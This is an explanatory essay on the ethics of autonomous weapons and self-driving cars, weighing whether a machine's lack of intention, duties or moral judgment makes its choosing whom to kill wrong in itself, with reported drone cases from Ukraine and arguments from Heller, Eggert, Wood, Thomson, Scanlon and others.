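# Does it matter morally that a machine, not a person, makes the choice to kill?

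## What does it mean to hand a lethal choice to a machine?

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Armies have used simple ones for decades, such as guns that shoot down missiles and mines that explode when someone steps on them. Newer ones carry cameras and image-recognition software, and can search an area for tanks, trucks or people. Governments have discussed how to regulate them for more than ten years. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument, but did not settle whether it will be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

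Much of the debate is about mistakes, since a machine may take a farmer for a fighter. Some critics have another worry, which would remain even if machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers. A soldier who kills has reasons for doing it and can answer for it afterwards. Present machines seem to lack both the reasons and the ability to answer for what they do, and these critics think this gives people a reason not to let a machine choose who dies, however well it chooses. The same worry applies to self-driving cars, which may have to "choose" between one person's life and another's in a crash.

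### Who picks the target

People already use machines to kill in several ways, most of which leave the choice to a person. A pilot flying an armed drone by remote control, for example, sees the vehicle or soldier on a video feed and decides whether to strike. Ukrainian pilots fly explosive drones into their targets this way every day.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980 to protect ships from missiles, takes automation further. More than twenty countries besides the United States have adopted it. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it detects, evaluates and tracks a threat, fires, and checks the result without operator input. People still decide when to turn it on. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote American policy on such weapons, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that an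 operator can switch to the algorithm when too many missiles are coming in at once.

With decision-support systems, software recommends a target and a person decides whether to attack it. The Pentagon has announced a network of AI agents that would give commanders targeting information faster, and it says commanders stay in charge of every decision. But in its revised targeting doctrine, the Pentagon anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports.

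A drone can also choose its own target. In a New Scientist interview quoted at length in Crooks and Liars' *Ukraine Reveals Fully-Autonomous Drones Have Killed Their First Russians* (2026), the Ukrainian drone-maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy described a test of ten quadcopters roughly two years earlier. He said they flew three to five kilometres to the front and attacked whatever their software found, with no link to a human operator. The evidence is thin. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead soldiers and a wrecked truck, but nobody has released footage of the attack itself, according to 24 Kanal's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів*.

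A better-documented case comes from the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, where a small Russian drone killed three civilians in July 2026. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage concluded that people had sent it towards a petrol station and that its software then picked the precise target, most likely some propane tanks (IBTimes Australia, *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*). The drone hit a wall before reaching its target, and the debris killed the three civilians, according to *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (Tu.no, 2026). If the investigators are right, a machine chose what to attack, but neither the machine nor the people who sent it chose the people who died. The Ukrainian test is a clearer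 example of a machine choosing whom to kill, but the evidence for it is weaker.

Official definitions cover both the ship's gun and the hunting drone. The US Defense Department's definition, which Sari quotes, covers any weapon that can choose and attack targets by itself after someone has switched it on, and the United States intends this to include the Phalanx. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, also counts ship-defence guns and mines in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), and adds that such a weapon need not contain any AI. For the ICRC, these weapons are distinctive because the user cannot determine in advance who or what they will strike, or exactly when and where. The ICRC treats autonomous weapons as a fact of present wars, yet in August 2026 it and the United Nations had still not confirmed any battlefield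 use of "killer robots", according to ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026). The broad definition explains this apparent contradiction, because it includes guns that shoot at missiles, while "killer robots" suggests machines that hunt people.

A weapon is autonomous if it picks its own target, not simply because nobody can call it back. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, and it isn't autonomous. Horowitz gives the example of a radar-seeking missile from the 1980s. A pilot believes that a certain radar is a legitimate target and fires, and from then on no one controls the missile, even if the radar turns out to stand on a hospital. The missile is only semi-autonomous, because the pilot picked the radar. The United States (2020) made the same point with a missile that can recognise tanks. That missile is semi-autonomous if the operator identifies a tank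 and fires at it, but autonomous if she sends it to circle over an area and find a tank for itself.

A United Nations expert group drew a similar line in the report it adopted by consensus in September 2026. Its chair presented the outcome to the preparatory meeting for the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, and had explained in an earlier session how to read the wording. Attackers who have identified a particular enemy formation have chosen the target themselves, but if they specify only a class of targets and the system determines which members of it to strike, the system can count as autonomous.

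Even then, people choose what kind of target to attack, such as trucks or soldiers, and leave the machine to choose which truck or soldier. As Sari observes, most writers assume that people define a target profile, such as the features of an enemy vehicle, and that the weapon looks for something that matches it.

The philosopher Linda Eggert uses the term "autonomised harming" for cases in which an algorithm, not a person, decides whether and whom to harm. (Whether software literally "decides" anything is disputed; the word is shorthand here for the step that settles who gets hurt.) The term doesn't cover every use of an autonomous weapon, since a Phalanx that destroys a missile harms nobody. It does cover some harm done by machines that aren't weapons, such as self-driving cars. If a car's brakes fail on a steep street, it might either swerve into a wall and kill its passenger or carry straight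 on and kill a cyclist. No person makes that choice at the time, although engineers shaped it months or years before. The car differs morally from a weapon because nobody sent it out to hurt anyone, and neither the passenger nor the cyclist has done anything to deserve or invite harm.

### The moral vocabulary

An imaginary case can illustrate the terms philosophers use for killing in war. Invading soldiers have set up a mortar in a farmyard and are shelling a town. An officer defending the town has an armed drone within range. The farmer is hiding in the barn beside the mortar, and any strike that destroys the mortar will kill him too.

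The strike is *permissible* if the officer can carry it out without acting wrongly, all things considered. This is a moral standard, and the legal one may differ. Permissibility is also separate from blame. A terrified recruit who fires on the barn by mistake may have done something impermissible and still deserve little blame for it.

The mortar crew are *liable to be harmed*. By shelling the town they pose an unjust threat, so they have lost their right not to be killed, at least if killing them is necessary to stop the shelling. The officer does not wrong them by striking. A crew firing on civilians is also an easy case for some theorists who think that ordinary soldiers on both sides of a war may kill one another, whichever side is in the right.

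The farmer has lost no rights. His death is a *pro tanto reason* against the strike, meaning that it always counts against striking, though other reasons can outweigh it. If the shelling will kill fifty townspeople and the officer has no other way to stop it, she may have a *lesser-evil justification*, the claim that infringing someone's right is permissible because it prevents much greater harm. The farmer still has his right in that case, so if she strikes, his family can reasonably expect something from her side that the crew's families cannot, perhaps an apology or compensation.

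Some moral rules are *agent-relative*, meaning that their force depends on who acts. Suppose the crew's next shell will kill two people in the town, but they offer to stop firing if the officer shoots one innocent prisoner. Many philosophers hold that she must refuse. The rule "do not kill" forbids *her* to kill, but does not require her to minimize the number of killings by anybody, which would mean shooting the prisoner. Permissions can be agent-relative too. For example, a mother in the town may drag her own son into a cellar before she helps two strangers. Such rules are hard to apply when a machine selects the victim.

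### Objections that accuracy would answer

If the officer replaces her pilot with a drone that finds its own targets, the most familiar objection is that the drone will make mistakes. The ICRC warns that autonomous weapons struggle to tell civilians from combatants and to recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. In the farmyard, the drone might mistake the farmer's drainpipe for a mortar tube, or keep attacking after the crew have raised their hands.

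These are serious objections to many actual weapons, but they could lose their force as the technology improves. If drones came to recognise surrender more reliably than frightened or exhausted pilots do, the same concern for the innocent would be a reason to use the drone. Horowitz makes a version of this argument about existing weapons, which he thinks compare very well with the area bombing of the Second World War.

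Accuracy here includes moral judgement as well as recognising targets. Someone might grant that a drone can recognise a mortar but doubt that it can judge whether destroying one is worth a farmer's life, and that is also a doubt about whether the drone gets the answer right. Objections based on error would not apply to a drone whose strikes matched, case by case, those that a conscientious and well-informed officer would order. If letting this drone choose is still worse in some respect than letting the officer choose, the reason must be that a machine is choosing. Only objections of that sort bear on whether it matters *in itself* who or what makes the choice.

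Some objections to autonomous weapons would hold even if the weapons were perfectly accurate, but they don't address whether it matters that a machine makes the choice to kill. The ICRC lists escalation among the dangers of autonomous weapons, and cheap, reliable drones might well make wars easier to start or widen. Drones with human pilots might do the same if they were as cheap and reliable. The danger comes from how the weapons affect states' behavior, and it would be much the same whether a person or a machine picked the targets.

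Considering the imaginary drone has a practical use, even though no existing drone matches it. If every sound objection to machine killing is about error, a ban should lapse once machines pass a demanding enough test. But if some sound objection is not about error, passing the test would not remove it, though the lives that machines would save might still outweigh it.

### The form of the argument

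Arguments that a machine's choosing matters in itself appeal to different things that machines seem to lack, such as remorse or the capacity to take blame. Most of them share a form:

1. A machine lacks some feature that people have.
2. That feature bears on whether its possessor may kill.
3. Therefore people have a pro tanto reason not to delegate killing to the machine.

The argument gives only a pro tanto reason against using the drones, so someone can accept it and still send one. Suppose, with invented figures, that pilots kill a bystander in ten of every hundred strikes like the one on the farmyard, and that drones do so in four. The reason against using the drones would make their use wrong only if it outweighed the six innocent lives they save per hundred strikes.

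The argument can fail in three places. First, the machine may have the feature it is said to lack. If intending something only requires having a goal and adjusting one's behaviour to reach it, then a drone that corrects its course towards the mortar arguably intends to hit it. A critic can reply that real intention requires consciousness, or some grasp of what a death is, which present drones almost certainly lack. But the more the critic includes in the feature, the safer the claim that machines lack it, and the harder it is to show that *all* of what they lack matters to the rightness of a killing.

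The second step must show this, and it fails if the feature is irrelevant to permissibility. Suppose two pilots attack the farmyard on different days, with the same information and the same result. One grieves for the farmer and the other feels nothing. Most people would think less of the second pilot. It does not follow that only his strike was wrong, since both strikes stopped the shelling and did the same harm. Perhaps his lack of grief reflects badly on his character but has no bearing on whether his act was permissible. A defender of the second step needs a case in which adding or removing the feature changes whether the killing is permissible.

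The move from the second step to the conclusion is the easiest to overlook because it rests on an unstated premise, that whatever matters in a killer also matters in anything to which people delegate killing. This premise is too strong as it stands. An artillery shell feels no remorse and can take no blame, and nobody thinks this counts against firing one. The natural answer is that the gunner makes the choice, not the shell, and the gunner has all the features in question. A drone that selects its own target does part of what the gunner used to do, so its lack of those features might matter where the shell's does not. But the officer who launches the drone also has intentions, can regret the farmer's death, and can be held to account for it. A defender of the argument must explain why her having these features is not enough.

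Suppose the officer replaces the drone with a marksman who never misses and does not care whom he kills. Many people would fault her for choosing him. Their unease may only be about risk, because a man like that might turn his rifle on the farmer. If so, it should fade once they are certain that he will shoot only the crew, and an accurate enough drone should not trouble them either. If some unease remains, that is evidence that people have reason to care about whom they appoint to kill, apart from what the appointee will do. This would not quite settle the matter for machines, because the marksman could have cared and is at fault for not caring, whereas a drone that was never able to care has no such fault.

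## Who acts when an autonomous weapon kills?

If the officer's drone finds the mortar crew and kills them, she might say that she killed them and that the drone was only her weapon. If she is right, no machine chose who died, and a critic of machine killing has nothing to object to. The critic might answer that she only released the drone, and that the drone chose whom to kill. The disagreement matters most when the drone kills someone by mistake. If it kills the farmer, for example, whether the officer or the drone made the choice affects who killed him, and even whether anybody wronged him.

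### The weapon as a tool

The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller, in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), defends the officer's description. He argues that autonomous weapons only execute targeting rules that people gave them before switching them on, so they do not "decide" anything. Such a rule might tell a weapon to fire if a camera image matches a stored one with a probability above 95 per cent. Nobody can list in advance everything that will match, but Heller thinks the humans who chose what kinds of people and objects the weapon would attack have decided to kill. On his view, this already meets critics' demand that only a human may decide to take a life.

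The ICRC holds that an attack is ethical only if the attacker's intention is directly linked to the outcome, and it thinks an autonomous weapon breaks this link because its user cannot know the exact target. This objection doesn't depend on machines deciding anything. Heller answers that armies have long used weapons without knowing the exact target, and few people minded. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks out any submarine within its range after a helicopter crew drops it on a sonar contact. The CAPTOR mine, a deep-water weapon of the Cold War, fired a torpedo at any submarine that sounded Soviet. Soldiers also shoot at places where they only suspect an enemy, to make him move or fire back.

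These precedents show that a person can kill someone without having picked him out. But Heller's argument from rules is incomplete, because a person can follow someone else's rule and still decide. Suppose the officer orders a sentry to shoot any armed man who crosses the river. She made the rule, but the sentry also decides to shoot, because he understands what shooting a man is and could refuse. So if the drone decides nothing, it must be because it lacks something the sentry has, such as understanding. The critics agree that it lacks understanding, and they object to it for that reason.

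Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic make a similar complaint in a reply to Heller. They accept that machines do not decide as people do, but object that armies now use a machine where they used to rely on human judgement. A soldier who fires at a treeline without knowing who is there still understands what it means to kill a person. Someone who programs a weapon in advance may understand it too, but Schwarz and Renic doubt that programming is the same as deciding to kill at the moment of killing. They also think the torpedo and the mine are poor precedents for weapons that use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of features.

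In his rejoinder, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) asks how a human decision behind each killing is supposed to make war less violent. He argues from consequences that an army may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if the weapon can comply with the law of war at least as well as soldiers would. His question is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks human decisions make war less violent, but not to someone who thinks they matter in themselves. On the narrower question of who decides, Schwarz and Renic seem right that the officer decides less than a rifleman does. She decides that mortar crews in the valley will die, but not that this particular crew will, and if Heller is right, nobody makes that decision.

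### The machine as an agent

One might say instead that the drone decides. Eggert assumes, for the sake of argument, that an autonomous system's agency is its own. She means that it operates with considerable independence from people because of earlier human decisions, not that it acts out of respect for duty, and she leaves aside whether it could be conscious. She notes that an algorithm can follow fixed rules and still be unpredictable and uncontrollable. Autonomy also comes in degrees, so a weapon might do some things on its own and others under human control.

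Other philosophers disagree about whether AI systems are agents. In *Artificial Systems In-Between Humans and Artifacts*, Misselhorn argues that autonomous weapons are agents rather than mere artefacts, and that they can even be moral agents in a functional sense, though not in the full sense in which people are. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within objectives that people programmed.

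Some of this dispute is about how much the word "agent" should imply. Formosa and colleagues themselves distinguish basic agency from moral agency, and animals show why the distinction is useful. A wolf has goals, picks one deer out of a herd and changes course when the deer turns, but it has no duties and nobody blames it. A drone that searches a valley for mortars may be an agent in roughly this sense, or in a weaker one.

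Granting this does not refute the tool view, because an agent can also be a tool. If the officer sets a trained dog on the people in the farmyard and it bites the farmer, she has set a dog on him even though the dog picked him.

### Extending a will or taking over its work

Nathan Gabriel Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, agrees with Heller on whether machines decide, but he thinks that what a person does with a machine can be more or less her own. A *will-extending* system carries out what its user has already decided. She must know the system well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and she can limit what it might do by choosing where and when it operates and what it may attack. With a *will-offloading* system, the user stops judging and defers to the machine. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", where people set the rules for a weapon,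 and the "firing loop", where the weapon or a person carries them out. Wood thinks people control a weapon if they are in the policy loop, even if they are not in the firing loop.

His main example is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, engine noise and ground vibrations, using the same kinds of sensor as the Brimstone missile and the Brilliant Anti-Tank submunition. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. An officer who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or launch it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be on their machines. After launch, nobody can guide it or call it off.

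Wood still counts the weapon as an extension of her will. She wanted the armoured vehicles in a certain map square destroyed, and the weapon destroys them for that reason. If it hits a bulldozer, she took a risk, perhaps a wrongful one, but she did not lose control of her weapon, any more than a soldier loses control of a grenade when he throws it into a building full of enemies and it also kills a civilian he could not see.

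The Super aEgis II, a robotic gun turret designed for the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas, seems to leave much more to people. The international-relations (IR) scholar Toni Erskine explains in *AI and the future of IR* (2024) that the turret could find, track and shoot a person unaided, but its makers built the current version so that an operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the command to fire. If the operator simply accepts whatever target the turret has picked, though, he has handed over the judgement about whom to shoot. By Wood's standard the turret is then a will-offloading system, even though a person fires every shot.

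Wood himself applies the term mostly to software that recommends targets. Schwarz and Renic cite an account of the American targeting programme Project Maven in which a person may approve up to eighty targets an hour, or one every forty-five seconds. Opinio Juris' *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026) raises the same doubt about targeting software in Gaza and Ukraine: a person authorises the strike, but it is unclear how much judgement goes into the decision.

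Wood's argument is strongest where the officer can describe her targets in advance. The order "Destroy the tanks in this square" leaves the weapon much less to judge than "Destroy any mortar, unless the harm to bystanders would be excessive." When she launches the drone with the second order, she has no view about whether destroying this mortar is worth this farmer's life, because she does not know that either is there. The drone would have to settle this with a weighting that engineers chose or that it learned from data. So a single drone could extend her will when it recognises a mortar but take over her work when it weighs the farmer's life. She could prevent this by forbidding it to fire whenever it detects a bystander, but some mortars would then go on shelling the town.

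Wood also sets aside weapons that keep learning after launch. His argument assumes that people have ultimate control over the weapon's program, and with such weapons they might not.

### Agency without duties

Suppose now that the officer has tested her drone properly and sends it to a valley where good evidence indicates there are no civilians. The drone mistakes the farmer's drainpipe for a mortar and kills him. Most people would say somebody has wronged the farmer, but Eggert points out that it is surprisingly hard to say who.

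The difficulty comes from a standard view about rights, on which one person's right corresponds to other people's duties. The farmer's right not to be killed goes with a duty on others not to kill him, and a right is violated only when someone breaches such a duty. Put beside two further claims, this produces a puzzle:

1. Violating the farmer's right requires breaching a duty.
2. The drone has no duties, since it cannot recognise anyone's rights or act on them.
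3. In some cases, no person has breached a duty either.
4. In those cases, nobody has violated the farmer's right.

Eggert calls the drone's condition "Agency Without Duties". Human adults who can act independently normally also have duties to others, but she assumes that the drone can act independently without having such duties. The conclusion would matter to the farmer's family, because people generally owe more to victims of a wrong than to victims of an accident.

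One could accept the conclusion and call the farmer's death bad luck, like a lightning strike or a shark attack. Eggert finds this too casual about people's rights. A pedestrian hit by a driverless car does not seem to be in the same position as one hit by a trolley that the wind set rolling. This is more a conviction than an argument, and a defender of the bad-luck view could reply that this conviction is what is in dispute. But people built the drone to kill and sent it to the valley, which makes it obviously different from lightning. That difference makes "bad luck" hard to believe and suggests that any breach of duty was committed by some of those people.

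Judith Thomson's theory of rights offers another solution by rejecting the first claim. Thomson thought a right could be violated even when no agent is responsible. For example, if the wind blows a man off a cliff and he is about to crush you, he will violate your right not to be killed, even though he is doing nothing. On her account, this is part of why you may kill him to save yourself. On this view, the drone can violate the farmer's right in the same way, and the family has the stronger claim to compensation.

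Jeff McMahan objects to Thomson that rights constrain conduct. A falling boulder or a charging tiger cannot be under a moral constraint, so it cannot violate a right. Eggert finds this objection hard to answer. She suspects that philosophers would need a new kind of moral agent to fit machines into Thomson's theory, one that can violate duties but cannot meaningfully fulfil them. Even if a drone has violated the farmer's right, it also cannot apologise to his family or compensate them, and the theory does not explain why any *person* owes them anything.

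The remaining proposal is to build the drone to act as if it had duties. Eggert illustrates it with a "moral room", adapted from a thought experiment by John Searle. A woman sits in a closed room, receives moral problems and looks up the answers in a rulebook. She could answer every problem correctly without understanding what is at stake in any of them.

Eggert replies that fulfilling a duty involves knowing that one has it and what else one could have done. A machine that only imitates this lacks what she calls *moral receptiveness*, which is the capacity to notice the moral features of a situation, to reason about them even when the situation is new, and to want to get the decision right. (Whether a killer must also act for the right reasons is a separate question.) The proposal also has a simpler problem. A drone with a good rulebook might kill fewer farmers, but when it did kill one,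 either the drone would have malfunctioned or the rulebook would have been wrong. The drone would not have breached a duty in either case, so the puzzle would remain.

### Did the people who sent it breach a duty?

The natural reply to Eggert is that the third claim is false, because the officer or the drone's designers wronged the farmer. Wood (2024) holds that some person is almost always plainly responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for its consequences. The deaths in Zaporizhzhia fit this view well. Even if software picked the target, we don't need a theory of machine duties to say that the people who sent the drone wronged the civilians it killed.

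Eggert accepts that this reply works for many cases. Her concern is with machines that act so independently that no human breach of duty lies behind the harm. The careful officer is an example only if her duty was just to take reasonable care. In that case she fulfilled it, and nobody wronged the farmer. But then a careful gunner whose shell veers into the barn in a freak gust has not wronged him either. If her duty was not to kill innocent people, both she and the gunner breached it, though neither is to blame. This stricter duty fits better with the fact that people who kill someone in a blameless accident often feel that they owe the family something. Under either duty, the drone and the shell are morally alike in this respect, so the puzzle is not specific to machines.

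Someone who thinks of the drone as an agent might say that the gunner killed the farmer but the officer did not, because the drone's choice came between her act and his death. A human choice can make this sort of difference because people have duties of their own. If the sentry by the river disobeys his orders and shoots a child, he breaches those duties, and the killing is his and not the officer's. The drone has no duties to breach. When someone lets a tiger loose in a market, the tiger picks the victim, but we still think the person who opened the cage did wrong. The drone's lack of duties created the puzzle, but it is also a good reason to think that the duty stays with whoever released the drone.

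A few harms may be left over, such as those from a fault that no test could have revealed. "Bad luck" may be the right description of these after all, as it may be when the brakes fail on a well-maintained car. Whether anyone can fairly be *blamed* is a separate question, and is the subject of Robert Sparrow's argument about responsibility.

In practice, the officer may be tempted to think that the drone did the killing. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, considers this the most pressing ethical risk of military AI: commanders may use machines as an excuse to give up responsibility for their own judgement, whether or not machines ever acquire moral standing.

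### Could a machine have duties?

Eggert wrote about narrow AI, systems built for one task, such as identifying hostile targets. A drone that can only match images to mortars plausibly has no duties. But general-purpose language models can discuss at length whether a mortar is worth a farmer's life, and some developers are putting related models in charge of weapons. New Atlas reports that the American startup Scout AI makes software called Fury, which replaces the usual hand-written if-then instructions with a large pre-trained model. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, models of this type take in video of their surroundings and an instruction in plain language, and output commands for a robot. In a demonstration that TechSpot describes, an off-road vehicle drove to its waypoint and launched drones, one of which blew up a truck, all without human intervention. Anthropic, by contrast,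 refused in February 2026 to let its language models run fully autonomous weapons.

General-purpose models make the tool view harder to defend. In the cases Heller considers, a person has always chosen what kinds of thing the weapon will attack. If the officer tells a general-purpose model to "stop the shelling", the model has to work out whether that means attacking the mortar, the lorry that brings the shells or the man with the radio. Wood's standard also requires the officer to foresee the model's answer, which she would struggle to do.

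Davidovic's *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) examines an earlier stage, when armies use agents built on language models to analyse and combine intelligence. According to BABL AI's published account of the argument, the system has already made the key decisions behind a recommendation by the time an operator sees it. A person who then approves the strike is relying on an interpretation of the intelligence that no person produced.

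Language models also weaken part of Eggert's case against imitation duties. She doubted that engineers could write down, or that a machine could learn, why it may be permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one but not to push someone into its path to save the five. Language models can now explain this distinction and apply it to new cases, which seems to be a good deal of the moral reasoning she had in mind. It is much less clear that they recognize anything as a moral matter or want to get it right.

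Most recent work on the question is sceptical. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) grants that there are real questions about how well these models use morally relevant information, but denies that they have moral competence in a sense that includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that a responsible agent must own its commitments, that a language model owns none, and that the randomness in how it picks its words does not turn them into choices. Keshet relies partly on the fact that such a model can be fully described as a mapping from inputs to probable outputs. This proves little by itself, since a complete description of a human brain might not mention reasons either.

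*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* offers better evidence, observing that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and has no stable one. A person who would defend killing the farmer or sparing him, depending on how someone phrased the question, is committed to neither. But this may be true only of present models, because better training could make later ones more consistent.

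*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) notes that philosophers also disagree about whether a bearer of duties must be conscious. Erskine argues that it need not be, since states and companies have duties. A state feels nothing, but it can deserve blame for starting an unjust war. On her view, a state can bear duties because it can deliberate, reflect on its reasons and past conduct, and act on the result. It can also commit itself to a policy that each of its members would have voted against individually. A machine with the same capacities would bear duties too. One might reply that states can grasp their duties only because they are made up of people who can, and no machine is made up of people. If so, the comparison shows that a moral agent need not be a single conscious being, but leaves open whether it must include conscious beings.

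Erskine did not require a machine to be conscious to have duties, but she still concluded in 2024 that no existing machine had them. She classed both ChatGPT and the Super aEgis II as tools because they lacked *reflexive autonomy*, which requires a machine to be able to evaluate and revise the algorithms people gave it and act on reasons of its own. Current language models can criticise an instruction, refuse it and change their plans when someone objects. They do not ordinarily rewrite the training behind these responses, but people cannot rewrite their upbringing at will either. The best general-purpose models may be close to having reflexive autonomy if it only requires reflecting on one's instructions and sometimes departing from them, but Keshet's objection still stands if the reasons must be the machine's own in some deeper sense.

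A machine that did have duties could breach them, and Eggert's puzzle would have a simple solution, because the drone itself would have wronged the farmer. The officer might have wronged him too, as she might if she had sent a soldier she had reason to distrust. But armies might not want such a weapon. Some engineers hope to build weapons that are fully autonomous and certain to respect the ethics of war. Erskine thinks this hope is close to incoherent, because a machine that can act on its own reasons can also choose to break the rules.

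## Do the reasons behind a killing affect whether it is permissible?

People judge a killing partly by the killer's reasons. A soldier who shoots an enemy to protect a village seems better than one who shoots the same man for pleasure. If reasons can also determine whether a killing is permissible, a machine that has no reasons may lack something that permissible killing requires. Philosophers usually examine whether reasons matter in this way through an example of two imaginary pilots.

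### Two bombers

A tactical bomber attacks an arms factory to reduce an unjust enemy's supply of weapons, knowing that her bombs will also kill civilians nearby. A terror bomber attacks civilians to demoralize the enemy into surrendering. Many people think that only the tactical bomber may go ahead, even if both raids would kill the same number of people and shorten the war by the same amount.

The doctrine of double effect offers an explanation. Its central idea, which philosophers trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, is that intending harm is harder to justify than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. In a common version, an act with a good and a bad effect is permissible only if it meets four conditions:

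1. The act is not wrong in itself.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not a means to the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify the bad one.

The tactical bomber can meet all four conditions, but the terror bomber cannot, even if he hates killing civilians, because their deaths are his means of winning.

The two pilots would also respond differently if the facts changed. In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman observed that someone who intends a result looks for ways to bring it about and rejects other plans that would get in its way. The terror bomber would refuse a useful troop movement if it might prompt the civilians to flee. If they fled anyway, he would have to find out where they had gone, whereas the tactical bomber would be glad they had left.

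Jonathan Bennett raised a well-known difficulty for the doctrine of double effect. Strictly, the terror bomber only needs the enemy to believe that the civilians are dead until the war ends, so he could describe their actual deaths as a side effect of making them look dead. Almost nobody accepts this excuse, but defenders of the doctrine have struggled to state a rule that excludes it and still permits tactical bombing.

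### Thomson and Scanlon's objection

Judith Thomson thought that a person's intentions affect how we should judge him, but not whether his act is permissible. In *Self-Defense* (1991) she imagined a pilot ordered to bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She argued that if he asked whether he may do it, it would be very odd to tell him that he may if he would be aiming at the factory but not if he would be aiming at the children. He needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war, and he cannot learn about them by examining his own intentions.

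She later made the same point about a doctor. Suppose a dying patient needs a dose of morphine that will end his pain but also kill him, and that it is permissible to give it. If the only doctor on duty hates the patient and wants him dead, the patient should not have to suffer until a kinder one arrives. Her hatred makes the doctor a worse person, but she may still give the injection.

T. M. Scanlon developed this view in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), where he argued that terror bombing is wrong whatever the pilot intends. Killing civilians is normally wrong, he wrote, and the rules of war make an exception for attacks on military targets whose expected advantage is large enough. The exception does not cover a raid on an ordinary suburb, which has no such target. If the suburb contains a factory whose destruction would bring a large enough military advantage, even a pilot who hopes to terrorise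 people is permitted to bomb it. Scanlon accepted that intentions can matter indirectly, as evidence about what someone will do next, since a terror bomber is more likely to come back if the civilians survive.

A defender of double effect can reply that the pilot chooses a plan as well as when to press the button. An adviser could sensibly tell him that he may carry out a plan to destroy the factory but not a plan to kill children, since the plans would lead him to do different things if the children left. Scanlon can accept this, because it concerns what the pilot might do. The views conflict only over a raid in which both plans would lead the pilot to do the same thing, because he has one bomb, one target and no chance to adjust. Thomson and Scanlon hold that if the tactical bomber may drop that bomb, so may the terror bomber. People's convictions about this case differ, and neither side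 has an argument that the other must accept.

### A weapon without intentions

Suppose an autonomous aircraft with no intentions bombs the factory. On Thomson and Scanlon's view, its lack of intentions does not affect whether the strike is permissible. The army has to ask what the aircraft will hit, who will die and what the strike will achieve, as it would if a pilot were flying.

If the doctrine of double effect only forbids killers to intend harm, a machine that intends nothing can never violate it. An army could then perhaps make terror bombing permissible by automating it. Eggert raises the same worry about a robot that could push a man off a footbridge to save five others. Automation usually would not make the bombing permissible, because an officer who sends the aircraft to terrorise a suburb intends the deaths as fully as a pilot would. But suppose she orders it to do whatever will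 end the war soonest, and its software selects houses to bomb. She did not intend those deaths, and by assumption neither did the aircraft, yet the deaths were the means by which the war ended. A defender of the doctrine must either find an intention in this case or explain why the raid is wrong without appealing to intention.

One could also read the doctrine as requiring whoever kills to do so for a good reason. A machine without reasons would then never meet the requirement, however well it chooses its targets.

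### Can moral judgment be written down?

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, defend a requirement of this kind. They wanted an objection to autonomous weapons that better engineering could never answer, and they hoped it would not also condemn driverless cars. They begin with an argument about moral judgment, which Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015) sets out in three steps:

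1. A weapon can exercise moral judgment only if people can codify moral judgment, meaning reduce it to a complete list of rules.
2. Nobody can codify moral judgment.
3. Therefore autonomous weapons cannot exercise it.

The second step has respectable support. Suppose engineers give a drone the rule "Do not fire on anyone with raised hands." An artillery spotter then raises both arms to direct his gunners. The engineers add an exception for people who are signalling, but it also covers a soldier who waves his shirt to surrender. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle the code, cases would turn up in which applying it mechanically seemed wrong. Jonathan Dancy went further and denied that moral judgment involves general principles at all. Purves and colleagues add that even philosophers who believe in such principles, including John Stuart Mill, accept that people need judgment to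 apply them.

They leave open what judgment requires instead of rules. It might require the ability to adjust one's principles and one's verdicts about cases until they fit together, the ability to see certain facts as moral considerations, moral imagination, or experiences that feel a certain way. They think a computer could not have any of these.

The first step was doubtful in 2015 and looks more doubtful now. Philosophical Disquisitions objected that year that a machine could infer its own principles from a large set of cases, without a programmer having to list them. Language models learn in roughly this way. A trained network might still count as a code, with billions of numbers in place of rules. But McDowell denied that people could state a code and apply it mechanically. He did not deny that some process in the brain produces moral judgments, and for all anyone knows, billions of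 numbers could describe that process too. If such numbers count as a code, it is no longer obvious that human judgment can't be codified, and if they don't, a machine may be able to judge without a code.

Sparks, in *Machines and Moral Judgment*, gives a better reason to doubt that present machines make moral judgments. Someone who judges an act right can step back from any rule or goal and ask whether following it would be right. A machine that perfectly followed the correct moral theory, or that had learned to predict people's verdicts, would not be doing this. But Sparks sees no reason to think that machines could never do it, so the argument does not establish the permanent barrier that Purves and colleagues were looking for.

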